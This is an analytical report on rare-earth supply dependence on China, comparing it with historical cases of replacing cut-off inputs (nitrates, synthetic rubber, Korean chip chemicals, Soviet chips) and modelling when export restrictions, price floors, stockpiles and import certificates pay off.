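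New producers also depend on China for equipment and expertise. The October rules covered machines for milling, separating and refining rare earths, and China also restricted skilled workers and technology from going to foreign projects. The suspension gives new plants time to buy what they need, but it could end in January 2027. Some companies are trying methods that would avoid the usual Chinese process, such as chromatography, which separates the elements as they pass through a column of material. CSIS says specialists don't generally consider chromatography ready for large-scale production.

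### When buyers could do without China

CSIS expects MP Materials and Lynas to meet a considerable portion of American defence needs by the end of the decade, but doubts that they can also supply commercial industry. The dates in this table are based on that forecast and on the average of eight years that a newly announced mine takes to open. They are rough, especially for civilian buyers.

| Stage of production | Progress outside China | Enough for most American weapons | Enough for most civilian buyers outside China |
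|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and separating light rare earths | Established commercial production | Late 2020s | Early 2030s |
| Mining and separating heavy rare earths | First commercial dysprosium in 2025 | About 2030 | Mid-2030s or later |
| Making magnets | New plants in the United States and Estonia in 2025 | About 2030 | Early to mid-2030s |

American weapons makers would need about five years from April 2025 to catch up, and carmakers perhaps ten. The armed forces need less material and can pay more for it. Even so, they will probably miss their own deadline of 1 January 2027, when American defence manufacturers must stop using rare earths and magnets from China. CSIS doubted in 2026 that enough alternative supply would be ready by then.

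Magnets for civilian buyers could arrive earlier than the table suggests, because a factory takes less time to build than a mine. Companies have planned less magnet capacity than mining and refining capacity, partly because carmakers are reluctant to commit to years of orders at a higher price. The supply of heavy elements is harder to speed up, because more spending can't quickly produce a deposit rich enough to mine.

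Competing with China on cost may take even longer. MP Materials needs a guaranteed price well above what neodymium sold for in 2025, and a carmaker that pays that much has to compete with Chinese carmakers that don't. If governments stop paying the difference before the new plants become cheaper to run, the plants could close, as Mountain Pass did in 2015.

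## How long buyers took to replace an input: nitrates, rubber, Soviet chips and Korean chemicals

Buyers outside China may need five to ten years to replace its rare earths. Germany and the United States replaced critical inputs much faster during the world wars. Germany lost Chilean nitrate in 1914, the United States lost Asian rubber in 1942, and each replaced most of what it had lost within two or three years. The Soviet Union spent decades trying to match Western chips and never did. After Japan imposed export controls on three chipmaking chemicals in 2019, South Korea quickly found other sources for one but still buys most of another from Japan.

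### Germany and Chilean nitrate

Nitrates supply nitrogen, which farmers need for fertilizer and arms makers for explosives. In 1913 Chile's deposits still provided over half of the world's nitrogen, and Germany was Chile's largest customer (Bastias Saavedra 2014, *Nitrate*). Germany used 222,500 tons of nitrogen that year. About 52 percent came from Chile and 41 percent was a by-product of German gasworks (Travis 2015, *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*). Less than 2 percent came from a new method, the Haber–Bosch process.

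The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high temperature and about 200 times normal air pressure. The chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated it on a bench-top apparatus in July 1909. Carl Bosch and other engineers at the chemical company BASF then spent four years scaling it up for industrial production. They ran more than two thousand experiments to find a cheap catalyst. They also had to redesign the reactor, because hydrogen seeped into the steel and made it so brittle that it burst. BASF's plant at Oppau began production in September 1913, less than a year before the First World War.

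Britain's navy cut off Germany's direct supply of nitrate in December 1914, when it sank a German squadron near the Falkland Islands. German companies had some nitrate in stock, and the army had captured more than 20,000 tons in Antwerp. To make explosives from ammonia, factories first had to convert it into nitric acid, and BASF had found a suitable iron-based catalyst only in July 1914. The government gave BASF a subsidy of six million marks in January 1915, and the company began making concentrated nitric acid in May, five months after the cutoff.

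Oppau had started at 20 tons of ammonia a day in 1913 and reached 250 by the beginning of 1917. A second plant, at Leuna, shipped its first ammonia in April 1917, less than a year after construction began. By the end of the war the two plants made 650 tons of ammonia a day, or about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, compared with the 116,000 tons Chile had supplied in 1913.

For much of the First World War, German munitions depended heavily on cyanamide, a nitrogen compound made by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen. The Haber–Bosch process often gets too much of the credit for replacing Chilean nitrate. Making cyanamide took a lot of electricity, but several German works were already doing so. They raised their output about twentyfold, to nearly 600,000 tons a year, which would have contained about 120,000 tons of nitrogen. Cyanamide alone could eventually have supplied as much nitrogen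 as Germany had bought from Chile.

Together, the two processes probably passed Chile's pre-war volume during 1917, so catching up took two to three years. By then Germany needed more nitrogen than before the war, because its army was using so many explosives. Chilean nitrate had been the cheapest source of nitric acid before the war. Cost mattered little during the war, and synthetic nitrogen displaced Chilean nitrate on the world market only afterwards. Bastias Saavedra cites a view that Germany would have lost the war by 1915 without synthetic nitrogen. If so, Britain's control of the sea gave it enough leverage to decide the war, but only for a few months.

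### American synthetic rubber

Japan conquered Malaya, Singapore and the Dutch East Indies in early 1942. The region's plantations had supplied nearly all of America's rubber, and a newly planted tree takes six or seven years to mature, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*. The United States used about 600,000 tons a year in peacetime (Wilson, in *The Present Status of Our Rubber Supply*). It had about 530,000 tons in stock, which officials could stretch to last roughly eighteen months.

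The German company I.G. Farben had already developed a synthetic rubber called Buna S, made from the chemicals butadiene and styrene, and German firms were using it in tyres by 1938. Solo (1959) explains in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, that Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights through a patent-sharing agreement. But synthetic rubber made up less than 1 percent of American rubber consumption in 1941.

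The government had wasted more than a year. In August 1940 an official committee recommended building plants to make 100,000 tons a year, at a cost of about $100 million. Officials who doubted the risk of war cut the plan to 40,000 tons, then to four pilot plants of 2,500 tons each. In May 1941 they went back to 40,000. Soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, they raised the target to 800,000.

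The attorney general exempted the rubber companies from antitrust law so they could pool their patents, and by March 1942 they had agreed on a common recipe. The government paid for nearly all of the 51 plants and leased them to companies for a dollar a year. The programme cost about a third as much as the Manhattan Project. Production of the government's version of Buna S rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945, according to PSLC, an educational website about polymers.

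The synthetic rubber programme fell far short of its target for 1943, which planners expected to be the critical year. They asked for 596,000 tons of all types and got about 37 percent of that. Most of the shortfall came from plants that made butadiene from petroleum. These plants used new processes that were hard to run at full scale, and they competed with aviation fuel production for equipment and raw materials. Plants that made butadiene from alcohol, a method already proven in other countries, accounted for a third of planned capacity but produced more than four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943. Some ran at twice their designed output.

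The supply of synthetic rubber caught up with demand in the second quarter of 1944, about two and a half years after Pearl Harbor. Frank Howard, who ran Standard Oil's research arm, had predicted in 1941 that it would take 24 to 30 months. The replacement was still incomplete, because manufacturers had to make aircraft tyres and large truck tyres entirely from natural rubber. In 1944 the country was accumulating synthetic rubber it couldn't use while its stock of natural rubber ran dangerously low. At the end of the war natural rubber still met about 30 percent of American needs.

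American Affairs calls the US synthetic rubber programme a triumph, while Solo says it failed to meet its own objectives and that only a lucky turn in the war prevented serious harm. They mostly agree on the facts. The United States built a huge industry very quickly, but it started late and would have had far too little rubber if the Allies had invaded France in 1943.

Buna S, a synthetic rubber, cost 36 cents a pound during the war, compared with a peacetime average of about 10 cents for natural rubber, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*. Butadiene from petroleum later became much cheaper than butadiene from alcohol, and within a few decades synthetic rubber supplied most of the world's demand for rubber.

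Pooling patents helped companies copy a known product but gave them little reason to invent a better one. Solo points out that a company running a government plant earned the same fee and royalty whether or not it improved the process. Morris (2017), in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, also judges the joint research a failure and concludes that competition would have produced more innovation.

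### South Korea's three chemicals

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each contract to export three chemicals to South Korea. They were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in flexible displays. Japan said South Korea had not done enough to prevent the resale of strategic goods. Many people linked the decision to a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japan had forced to work during the Second World War.

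Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of these chemicals to South Korea with its exports of other products and to other countries. They estimated that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports by 88 percent, but found no fall for the other two chemicals. Among photoresists, Japan had restricted only those for EUV lithography, and in December 2019 it allowed three-year bulk licences for some of those sales. The episode therefore tested South Korea's ability to replace hydrogen fluoride, but not the other two chemicals.

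In 2018, Japan supplied 32 percent of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports by value, and China supplied 63 percent. These figures understate South Korea's dependence on Japan because they combine different grades. Two Japanese companies, Morita and Stella Chemifa, shared the world market for the high-purity grade, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*.

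Korean companies did replace some of the Japanese supply. ETNews reported that SoulBrain doubled its planned output of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride and that SK Materials learned to make the high-purity gas. Japan's share of South Korea's imports stayed at around 10 percent from 2020 to 2022, according to Asia Economy. In mid-2021 a Korean trade official said there had been no major supply problems since the controls began.

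Other parts of the apparent replacement still depended on Japan. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States almost doubled after the controls, and Makioka and Zhang suggest that some of it may have gone on to South Korea. Japanese companies also increased production inside South Korea, which protects Korean buyers from Japanese export controls but leaves much of the know-how with Japanese companies. Japan also started approving exports again, and shipped 794 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in December 2019, up from about one ton in November (Kwon, in *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*).

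Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, and its share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports rose above 20 percent that year, so some Korean buyers had apparently switched suppliers only because they had to. But the share was still well below the 2018 level of at least 40 percent, so Japanese companies seem to have permanently lost some customers. Morita, which sent more than 90 percent of its exports to South Korea, had been unable to sell hydrogen fluoride there for six months.

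South Korea has made much slower progress with photoresist. Japan's share of its photoresist imports fell from 93 percent in 2018 to 65 percent in 2024, partly because South Korea bought more from Belgium (SemiMedia, 2025). The Korean company Dongjin Semichem developed a photoresist for an older kind of lithography. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big chipmakers, had invested in Inpria, an American maker of EUV photoresist, but the Japanese company JSR then bought it (Jang, in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*).

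### CoCom and the Soviet policy of copying

The Soviet Union faced restrictions on many technologies. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which eventually included most NATO countries and Japan. Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technologies they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members could ask for exceptions. It closed in 1994.

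Soviet engineers responded by copying. They based their first planar integrated circuits, the kind that all modern chips descend from, on six chips from a series that the American company Texas Instruments announced in 1961 (The CPUShack Museum, *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits*, 2025). They developed their first mass-produced DRAM, a type of memory chip, in 1975, five years after Intel's (Hackaday, *The First Mass Produced DRAM of the Soviet Union*, 2024). The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, created a department in 1963 to obtain Western technology and had about a thousand agents on this work by the early 1980s.

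The Soviet Union repeatedly made working versions of Western chips, but it could not make enough of them. Its copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would be about 60,000 to 600,000 chips. The armed forces had enough computers for their most important projects, but civilian industry faced shortages.

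Low volume also made it harder to improve production. When a factory makes millions of chips, its engineers soon learn which steps ruin the most, and the share of usable chips rises. With only a few thousand, they learn slowly, and the chips stay expensive and unreliable.

Western companies meanwhile kept designing better chips. If memory capacity doubles every two years, a country that always copies four-year-old chips stays at a quarter of the leader's capacity, even if it copies them perfectly. By the mid-1980s American and Japanese companies were producing chips with probably four times the memory of any the Soviet Union had made, even as samples. The CIA expected the American lead in computers to grow slightly over the rest of the decade.

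### Controls or the Soviet system?

A memory factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, suggests that access to Western technology was often not the main problem. The Soviet Union bought the complete factory, with detailed documentation, from a Japanese company. The company handed it over in 1976 and stopped making that kind of memory itself the same year. The factory was designed to make 120 million bits of memory a year but made fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months. The CIA reported that the equipment was fine but Soviet metals were too poor in quality.

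The CIA blamed the wider Soviet lag mainly on central planning. Managers were rewarded for meeting quotas, so they had little to gain from risking a new process. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and design institutes sometimes produced chips that factories had to redesign before they could make them. The historian Chris Miller, quoted by Big Think, adds that American chipmakers had a huge civilian market and suppliers in Europe and Asia, while the Soviet industry had neither.

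But controls probably mattered too. The US Defense Department, using documents from a Soviet defector, estimated that the Soviet effort to acquire technology cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. If stolen and smuggled technology helped that much, better enforcement would have kept the Soviet Union further behind. The estimate is not very reliable, though, because the official who ran the department's export controls had put the lead at only two to five years in 1978, and the department had an interest in showing that leaks were dangerous.

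*Selling the Russians the Rope* found that the Soviet Union learned well from foreign technology where its own skills were already high, notably in military industries, and poorly in the lagging industries that imported most of the technology. Controls on military technology were therefore more likely to cause delay than controls on ordinary industrial equipment. Most likely, CoCom added a few years to the Soviet lag in some important technologies, and the economic system kept the Soviet Union from ever closing the gap.

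*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, puts even more weight on the Soviet system. One of the three lessons it draws from CoCom for today's controls on China is that lists of banned goods tend to grow. In the late 1970s American officials shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how for making them. That made it harder to separate military from civilian technology, and the Defense Department was still trying to control personal computers after shops everywhere were selling them.

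Another lesson is that banned technology gets through export controls. CoCom granted thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved. American and West German companies helped the Soviet Union build its most advanced chip factory. According to the article, China is also obtaining banned technology and is much better at using it than the Soviet Union was.

Controls also strain alliances. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. CoCom's members had fairly little to lose, since the Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea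 and Taiwan, so today's governments have stronger reasons to resist controls.

The article makes a good case that controls on China will be harder to maintain. It is weaker evidence that such controls achieve little, because the Soviet economy's poor use of technology obscures most of their effect. Countries that use machines well lose more when they can't buy them.

### What made catching up faster or slower

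The table compares the replacements at each stage of catching up. Times run from the cutoff, except for Soviet chips, which faced controls from the start.

| Replacement | First use | Enough volume | Competitive cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German synthetic nitrogen | Before the cutoff; nitric acid from BASF after 5 months | 2 to 3 years | After the war |
| American synthetic rubber | Before the cutoff, in small amounts | About 2½ years, except for heavy tyres | After the war |
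| Korean hydrogen fluoride | Within about 2 years | 1 to 2 years, with help from imports | For some buyers |
| Korean photoresist | Some types only | Not by 2024 | Not by 2024 |
| Soviet microprocessors | 4 to 7 years after each American original | Never | Never |

Having a process that already worked did the most to shorten the time buyers took to replace an input. Haber–Bosch took four years to go from the laboratory to a factory. If Germany had begun that work in December 1914 and gone no faster, Oppau would have opened just after the war ended. The American butadiene plants offer a closer comparison, because the same government built plants using alcohol and plants using petroleum at the same time. The proven alcohol process did far better in 1943 than the new petroleum processes, though partly because it didn't compete with aviation fuel.

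Simple products were also easier to replace. Ammonia is the same chemical wherever it comes from, so an arms factory could use Oppau's without redesigning its shells. A photoresist is a mixture that has to work with a particular machine and chip design. A chip factory needs many machines and very pure materials, and the plant in Yerevan shows how one poor material can ruin the output of good equipment.

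Much of the necessary know-how is held by people and hard to write down. Haber had published his method by 1913, and France won the right to use the ammonia patent after the war, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. Yet Travis describes Germany's former enemies as still struggling to catch up in the postwar years. Managers in the Soviet chemical industry made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve to include which way to turn it and how many hands to use.

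Buyers replacing nitrate and rubber also had a fixed standard to meet, whereas Soviet engineers had to match chips that kept improving. Chile could not improve its nitrate while Germany was building Leuna, and a tyre that was good enough in 1942 was still good enough in 1944.

Customers can slow a replacement down or speed it up. Wartime armies had to accept more expensive materials, so new producers could sell almost everything they made that worked. A chipmaker can lose a whole batch of wafers to an impure chemical, so it tests a new supplier for a long time and may prefer the old one. But demanding customers also force a supplier to improve, and Soviet chipmakers got little useful feedback from their customers.

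Governments paid for much of the new capacity in Germany and nearly all of it in the United States, which let companies build plants that would have lost money in peacetime. The Soviet government also spent heavily on chips, so money alone isn't enough. State money seems to work best when companies already know how to make the product and mainly need money to make more of it.

These episodes are a biased sample, because people remember and write about successful replacements. The American wartime programme also backed projects that few people now remember. It asked for 60,000 tons of a new rubber called butyl in 1943 and got 1,373. It planned to expand production of another type, thiokol, then cancelled the project. A buyer that gives in, pays a higher price or quietly abandons a product may leave no replacement effort to study. The oil importers of the 1970s needed roughly nine to twelve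 years, and Japan still bought most of its rare-earth metal from China fourteen years after 2010. Two or three years is therefore close to the fastest that a large buyer can hope for, and estimates of replacement time based on nitrates and rubber will probably be too short.

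## When a supplier gains by using its leverage and when by holding back

The time buyers need to replace an input also affects whether a supplier gains by cutting off supply. A restriction may win a concession or slow a rival right away, but it gives buyers a reason to pay for alternatives. Once buyers have those, the supplier loses sales and influence, as OPEC did in the 1980s.

### A simple timing model

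In this illustrative model, a restriction brings the supplier a benefit worth B a year until replacements arrive after T years. From then on, the supplier permanently loses income or influence worth R a year. It discounts the future at an annual rate r. At 10 percent, €100 due in five years is worth about €61 today.

In today's terms, the benefits add up to B(1 − e^(−rT))/r and the losses to Re^(−rT)/r. The restriction pays if the benefits are larger, which means that

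B/R > 1 / (e^(rT) − 1)

The table gives the smallest ratio of B to R that makes a restriction worthwhile.

| Years until replacements arrive | r = 5 percent | r = 10 percent | r = 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

At a 10 percent discount rate, a supplier whose buyers need two years to find other sources must gain 4.5 times as much each year before they switch as it loses each year afterward. If buyers need 15 years, the supplier can come out ahead with a yearly gain less than a third the size of the later yearly loss. South Korea found other sources of hydrogen fluoride within about two years, while carmakers may need ten to replace China's heavy rare earths. Japan therefore needed a much bigger yearly benefit from its 2019 export controls, relative to what it stood to lose, than China does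 from its export licences.

Impatient governments will restrict supply more readily, because a leader who cares mostly about the next few years gives little weight to losses that will fall on a successor.

Nobody can measure B or R precisely, especially when the benefit is political and the loss is commercial. The model also compares restricting now with never restricting, but a supplier that expects its leverage to last can save it for a dispute in which B would be larger.

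### Use it or lose it

Saving leverage makes less sense if the rival is going to replace the input anyway. Suppose it would do so in D years without a restriction, and a restriction only speeds this up to T years. The supplier then loses R a year between T and D, not for ever, and the threshold falls to

(e^(−rT) − e^(−rD)) / (1 − e^(−rT))

With T at five years and a discount rate of 10 percent, the threshold is 1.5 if the rival would otherwise never replace the input. It falls to 0.61 if the rival would have taken ten years to replace it and 0.40 if it would have taken eight. If the rival is already working as fast as it can, T equals D, and any benefit justifies the restriction. Much of the argument over a restriction is therefore about D, which nobody can observe once the restriction is in force.

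The same formula covers a race that ends after D years, provided that losses after the end don't matter to the supplier. If the race ends before replacements arrive, the supplier loses nothing from the restriction while the race is on. This works only if the race settles something permanently, because otherwise the supplier has given up a market for a temporary lead.

A short race also favours acting early because some restrictions take years to have much effect. The factory in the earlier example was 12 machines short one year after the ban and 60 short after five years. A supplier that waited until the last year of the race would have wasted most of its leverage. A supplier of a fuel or a component could wait longer without losing as much.

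### The rare-earth game

In an October 2025 brief, Resources for the Future analysed China's choice as a game. China either restricts rare earth exports or continues them, and the rest of the world either waits or invests in its own supply. The brief describes the four outcomes in words, so the numbers below are invented to match those descriptions. Higher numbers mean better results.

| | Others wait | Others invest |
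|---|---|---|
| China keeps exporting | China 10, others 10 | China 8, others 8 |
| China restricts | China 12, others 4 | China 5, others 6 |

If China keeps exporting and the others invest in mines and plants, they pay for capacity they didn't need, and China loses market share. If China restricts exports and they invest, China loses both market share and the chance to charge more, because its customers can buy elsewhere.

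Resources for the Future concludes that when the two sides play only once, the status quo is the only stable equilibrium, since any departure from it would be worse for both. But it also expects China's revenue to rise if China restricts supply and the others wait, because buyers need rare earths badly enough to pay much more, and it says China may gain leverage in negotiations too. China would then do better by leaving the status quo, which contradicts the report's conclusion.

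If both sides choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable. China wants to restrict if the others wait, but if it restricts, they want to invest. If they invest, China wants to export, and if it exports, they want to wait. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. With these numbers, China restricts half the time and the others invest 40 percent of the time. On average China gets 9.2 and the others get 7, so both do worse than under the status quo.

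The brief's conclusion holds if China moves first and the others can respond quickly. China knows that restricting will lead them to invest, leaving it with 5, so it keeps exporting and gets 10. But opening a new mine takes about eight years, and China would get 12 a year in the meantime. That is 2 a year more than if it had kept exporting. Later, when it exports again but the others have their own supply, it would get 2 a year less. In the timing model, at a 10 percent discount rate, China should restrict if the others need more than about seven years to open a mine.

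The brief is more convincing about repeated play. It relies on the folk theorem from game theory, which shows that players who expect to keep meeting can sustain restraint that would break down in a single encounter, because each can punish the other later. The theorem also allows many other outcomes, so it doesn't show that restraint is likely.

Resources for the Future then compares a restriction lasting several years with a mild, brief one. The long restriction would keep prices high, encourage production elsewhere and leave China's processing plants underused. New producers might build too much, so that prices fell below their old level once China resumed exports. After the brief restriction, prices would fall before most new projects got far, and investors would lose interest. If China repeatedly imposed brief restrictions, though, some countries might start investing whatever the cost.

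The brief predicted that China would prefer temporary restrictions. Two days after it was published, China announced its much wider October rules, then suspended them the following month, which fits the prediction fairly well. The April licensing rules fit less well because they have been in force for about twenty months. China can keep a licensing system in place and vary how many applications it approves, so it has more options than restricting or exporting.

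### Why a supplier might bind itself

China would do better in the simultaneous game if it could convince others that it would never restrict exports. They would then wait, and its payoff would be 10 instead of 9.2. Clayton and colleagues reach a similar result in a model of payment systems, where a dominant supplier can keep more power by limiting how much it demands.

In an invented example, a bank earns 100 a year using a foreign payment service. If it relies on that service, the domestic alternative stays small and low in quality, and the bank would earn only 80 with it. The foreign supplier can then demand up to 20, leaving the bank with as little as 80. The bank's government can foresee this. If it bars the foreign service from the start, the domestic one attracts more users and improves, and the bank earns 85. The government therefore bars the foreign service, and the supplier gets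 nothing.

If the supplier instead commits to taking no more than 10, the bank keeps 90 by using the foreign service. The government allows the bank to use it, and both sides gain. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, committing to a small enough demand always leaves the supplier better off than making no commitment. In that model, countries that expect unlimited demands cut themselves off completely. Clayton and colleagues call this outcome extreme, and their more general model predicts only a tendency in that direction.

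Each country that leaves also makes the shared system less useful to the others, which can lead more of them to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". The loop should be weaker for magnets, which don't depend on a shared network.

The commitment has to be binding, because the supplier will be tempted to demand the full 20 once the bank depends on it. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations such as the World Trade Organization help powerful countries commit to limits on how they use their leverage, and that both China and the United States have become less willing to accept such limits. China's suspension of its October rules is a weak commitment, because a two-month extension gives little assurance to a manufacturer deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract with a supplier elsewhere.

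A supplier that withholds its product to slow a rival can't reassure that rival. But it can still promise everyone else that it won't use its leverage against them, so that they don't help fund alternatives the rival could also buy.

### Short restrictions, selective licences and low prices

A supplier that can't make a binding promise can still try to use its leverage without provoking a lasting response. It can keep the restriction short, but this works only if buyers stop investing in replacements when supply returns. If a six-month restriction led buyers to develop replacements within ten years, as a permanent one would, the supplier's yearly benefit during the restriction would have to be about 7.5 times its later yearly loss to break even, at a 10 percent discount rate. The ratio would be only 0.58 if the restriction stayed in force for the full ten years. A short restriction therefore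 makes sense mainly when buyers soon forget it, or when the concession it wins lasts much longer than the restriction.

Selective licences let the supplier put pressure on one country for longer while keeping its other customers. From November 2025 to September 2026, China sent the United States an average of 19.3 tonnes a month of the rare-earth compounds and metals covered by the April controls. That was 75 percent less than before the controls, according to figures from the fund manager Sprott in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Countries that still receive Chinese supplies have less reason to join the United States in paying for expensive alternatives.

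Selling to only some buyers creates large price differences, which tempt others to resell or to start producing. In mid-November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and about $9 in China. Dysprosium oxide cost nearly 22 times as much in Europe as in China. A refinery that could sell at the North American or European price today would be very profitable, but one that opens in several years may face a much lower price.

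Low prices are the most useful of these tactics against new producers. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) explains why an established supplier with a better product can keep rivals out. Once a new firm has paid for its factory, the established supplier can undercut it, and the new firm never recovers its investment. Potential rivals foresee this and stay away unless a customer pays their start-up costs. A customer that does so may benefit even if it never switches, because it can negotiate a lower price by threatening to switch.

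The established supplier loses this defence during a cut-off, because it can't undercut anyone while it isn't selling. In Park's model, buyers wait out a brief cut-off, but a long one gives new firms time to recover their costs, and the established supplier loses its monopoly permanently. Park was writing about Japan and South Korea, where the outcome was less clear-cut because Japan regained some of its hydrogen fluoride sales after lifting its controls. Park also concedes in a footnote that the established supplier's advantages would eventually drive the new suppliers out.

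The established supplier can also buy or partner with a newcomer, which in Park's model restores its power over the buyer. JSR's purchase of the photoresist maker Inpria had a similar effect on South Korea, whatever JSR's motive.

Generous supply can discourage buyers from looking for a substitute. Gerlagh and Liski (2008), in *Strategic resource dependence*, studied a seller with a limited stock of a resource and a buyer whose substitute takes time to build. In their model, the seller supplies more each year as the stock runs down, whereas the usual theory predicts it will supply less. The seller does this because the buyer worries more and more about running short during the changeover and needs a better deal to keep putting off the substitute. They quote a Saudi adviser who said in 2007 that high oil prices would encourage alternatives. Gerlagh and Liski (2014) add that when buyers don't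 know how much the seller has left, a large seller can use low prices to signal that supply is secure.

It is hard to tell whether a low price is a deliberate defence against rivals. *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* (Payne and Scheyder, 2026) reports that China came to dominate minerals by operating at a loss and holding prices down. But efficient plants and weak environmental rules can also produce low prices, and the price fall that ruined Molycorp was due in large part to smuggling and to users needing less of what it sold. Deliberate price cuts are also expensive. If a supplier sells 90 tonnes of a metal and its new rival sells ten, each dollar off the price costs the supplier nine times as much as the rival. But the supplier may not need to cut prices often if lenders expect it to do so and therefore refuse to finance new plants.

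### Price floors and purchase guarantees

A price floor reduces a lender's risk from falling prices. Suppose a new refinery needs $90 a kilogram to cover its costs and repay its loans, and Chinese producers sell at $60. At that price, the refinery loses $30 on every kilogram. If a government guarantees $110, as the Pentagon did for MP Materials, the refinery makes $20 a kilogram however low the market price falls. Chinese producers therefore have less reason to cut prices while the guarantee lasts.

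The floor costs nothing when the market price is above it. In February 2026 the price of neodymium-praseodymium reached about $123 a kilogram, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *From Diversify to Underwrite* (2026), so MP Materials needed no support then, but it later recorded $8.1 million in price protection income for the third quarter of 2026.

A price floor does not guarantee that anyone will buy the metal, so producers also want contracts for fixed amounts. In March 2026 the Japanese venture JARE agreed to take 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year from Lynas until 2038, at no less than $110 a kilogram, along with half of its heavy rare earths. If the market price of neodymium-praseodymium fell to $60, JARE would pay $250 million a year above market value for it. The guarantee moves the risk of low prices from Lynas to its Japanese backers, and a dominant supplier that wanted to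 make such guarantees unpopular could raise their cost by pushing prices down.

By late October 2026 Lynas had minimum prices for more than half its output. Private investors without that protection were more cautious. A Sprott fund that tracks rare-earth companies outside China fell by about 30 percent between the end of September and 24 November, despite high prices for scarce elements. Sprott blames much of the fall on investors selling holdings they had bought with borrowed money.

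### Stockpiles

Stockpiles are most useful against short restrictions, which a well-stocked buyer can wait out. They also weaken the case for longer restrictions, especially when buyers can replace the input soon. At a 10 percent discount rate, a year's stock raises the threshold in the timing model from 4.5 to 9.5 if buyers need two years to replace the input, but only from 0.58 to 0.69 if they need ten.

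A shared stockpile offers extra protection against selective restrictions. Suppose five countries of equal size each store enough for 90 days. Their combined stock could last one country 450 days if the supplier cuts off only that country, but sharing gains them nothing if it cuts off all five. The arrangement also depends on members keeping their word in an emergency, and Britain's refusal to send oil to the Netherlands in 1973 suggests they may not.

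The American stockpile programme, Project Vault, has $12 billion, of which $10 billion comes from the government's Export-Import Bank and the rest from private investors (The Deep Dive, *US Finalizes Critical Minerals Price Floor System*). In September 2026 the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria were committing $1 billion to buy and store minerals for it (Baskaran, *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*, 2026). Defence companies fear that the programme will compete with them for scarce materials and push up prices (MiningMX, *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn*, 2026). Filling a stockpile slowly while supply is plentiful would reduce this problem, but governments usually become interested in stockpiles after a shortage has begun.

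### Who pays

The IEA calls the extra cost of diversified supply a "mineral security premium" and compares it to insurance. The premium would be small for many finished products. Doubling the price of $50 worth of magnets would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of a $40,000 car. But refiners and magnet makers would have to pay the premium first, and they have much less room to absorb it and face Chinese competitors that wouldn't pay it at all.

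Governments can put the cost on taxpayers through subsidies or on buyers through tariffs. In February 2026 Vice President JD Vance proposed a minerals trading bloc that could use adjustable tariffs to keep imports from undercutting an agreed price. Resources for the Future's *Critical Mineral Policies for Supply Chain Diversification and Price Hedging* explains that such a tariff would set a common minimum price among the members, so that new plants could recover their costs. But each member would be tempted to leave the agreement to buy more cheaply, and China could retaliate.

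Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, points out that one country's taxpayers bear the cost of a subsidy while foreign buyers get part of the benefit. Governments acting separately therefore rely too much on tariffs. In Kranz's two-country example, these tariffs stop trade in at least half of the products.

Kranz proposes certificates that importers would have to buy. Suppose each tonne of magnets from a trusted producer created 1.5 certificates, and each tonne from China used up one. China could then supply at most 60 percent of the total. Companies that wanted Chinese magnets would pay the trusted producers for certificates, so the system would need no public money. If China cut its prices, greater demand for certificates would raise their price, which would protect the trusted producers' share. The system depends on customs officers measuring imports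 correctly, but magnets inside imported motors would be hard to count. Governments would also be tempted to keep the certificate revenue, which in Kranz's model again reduces trade.

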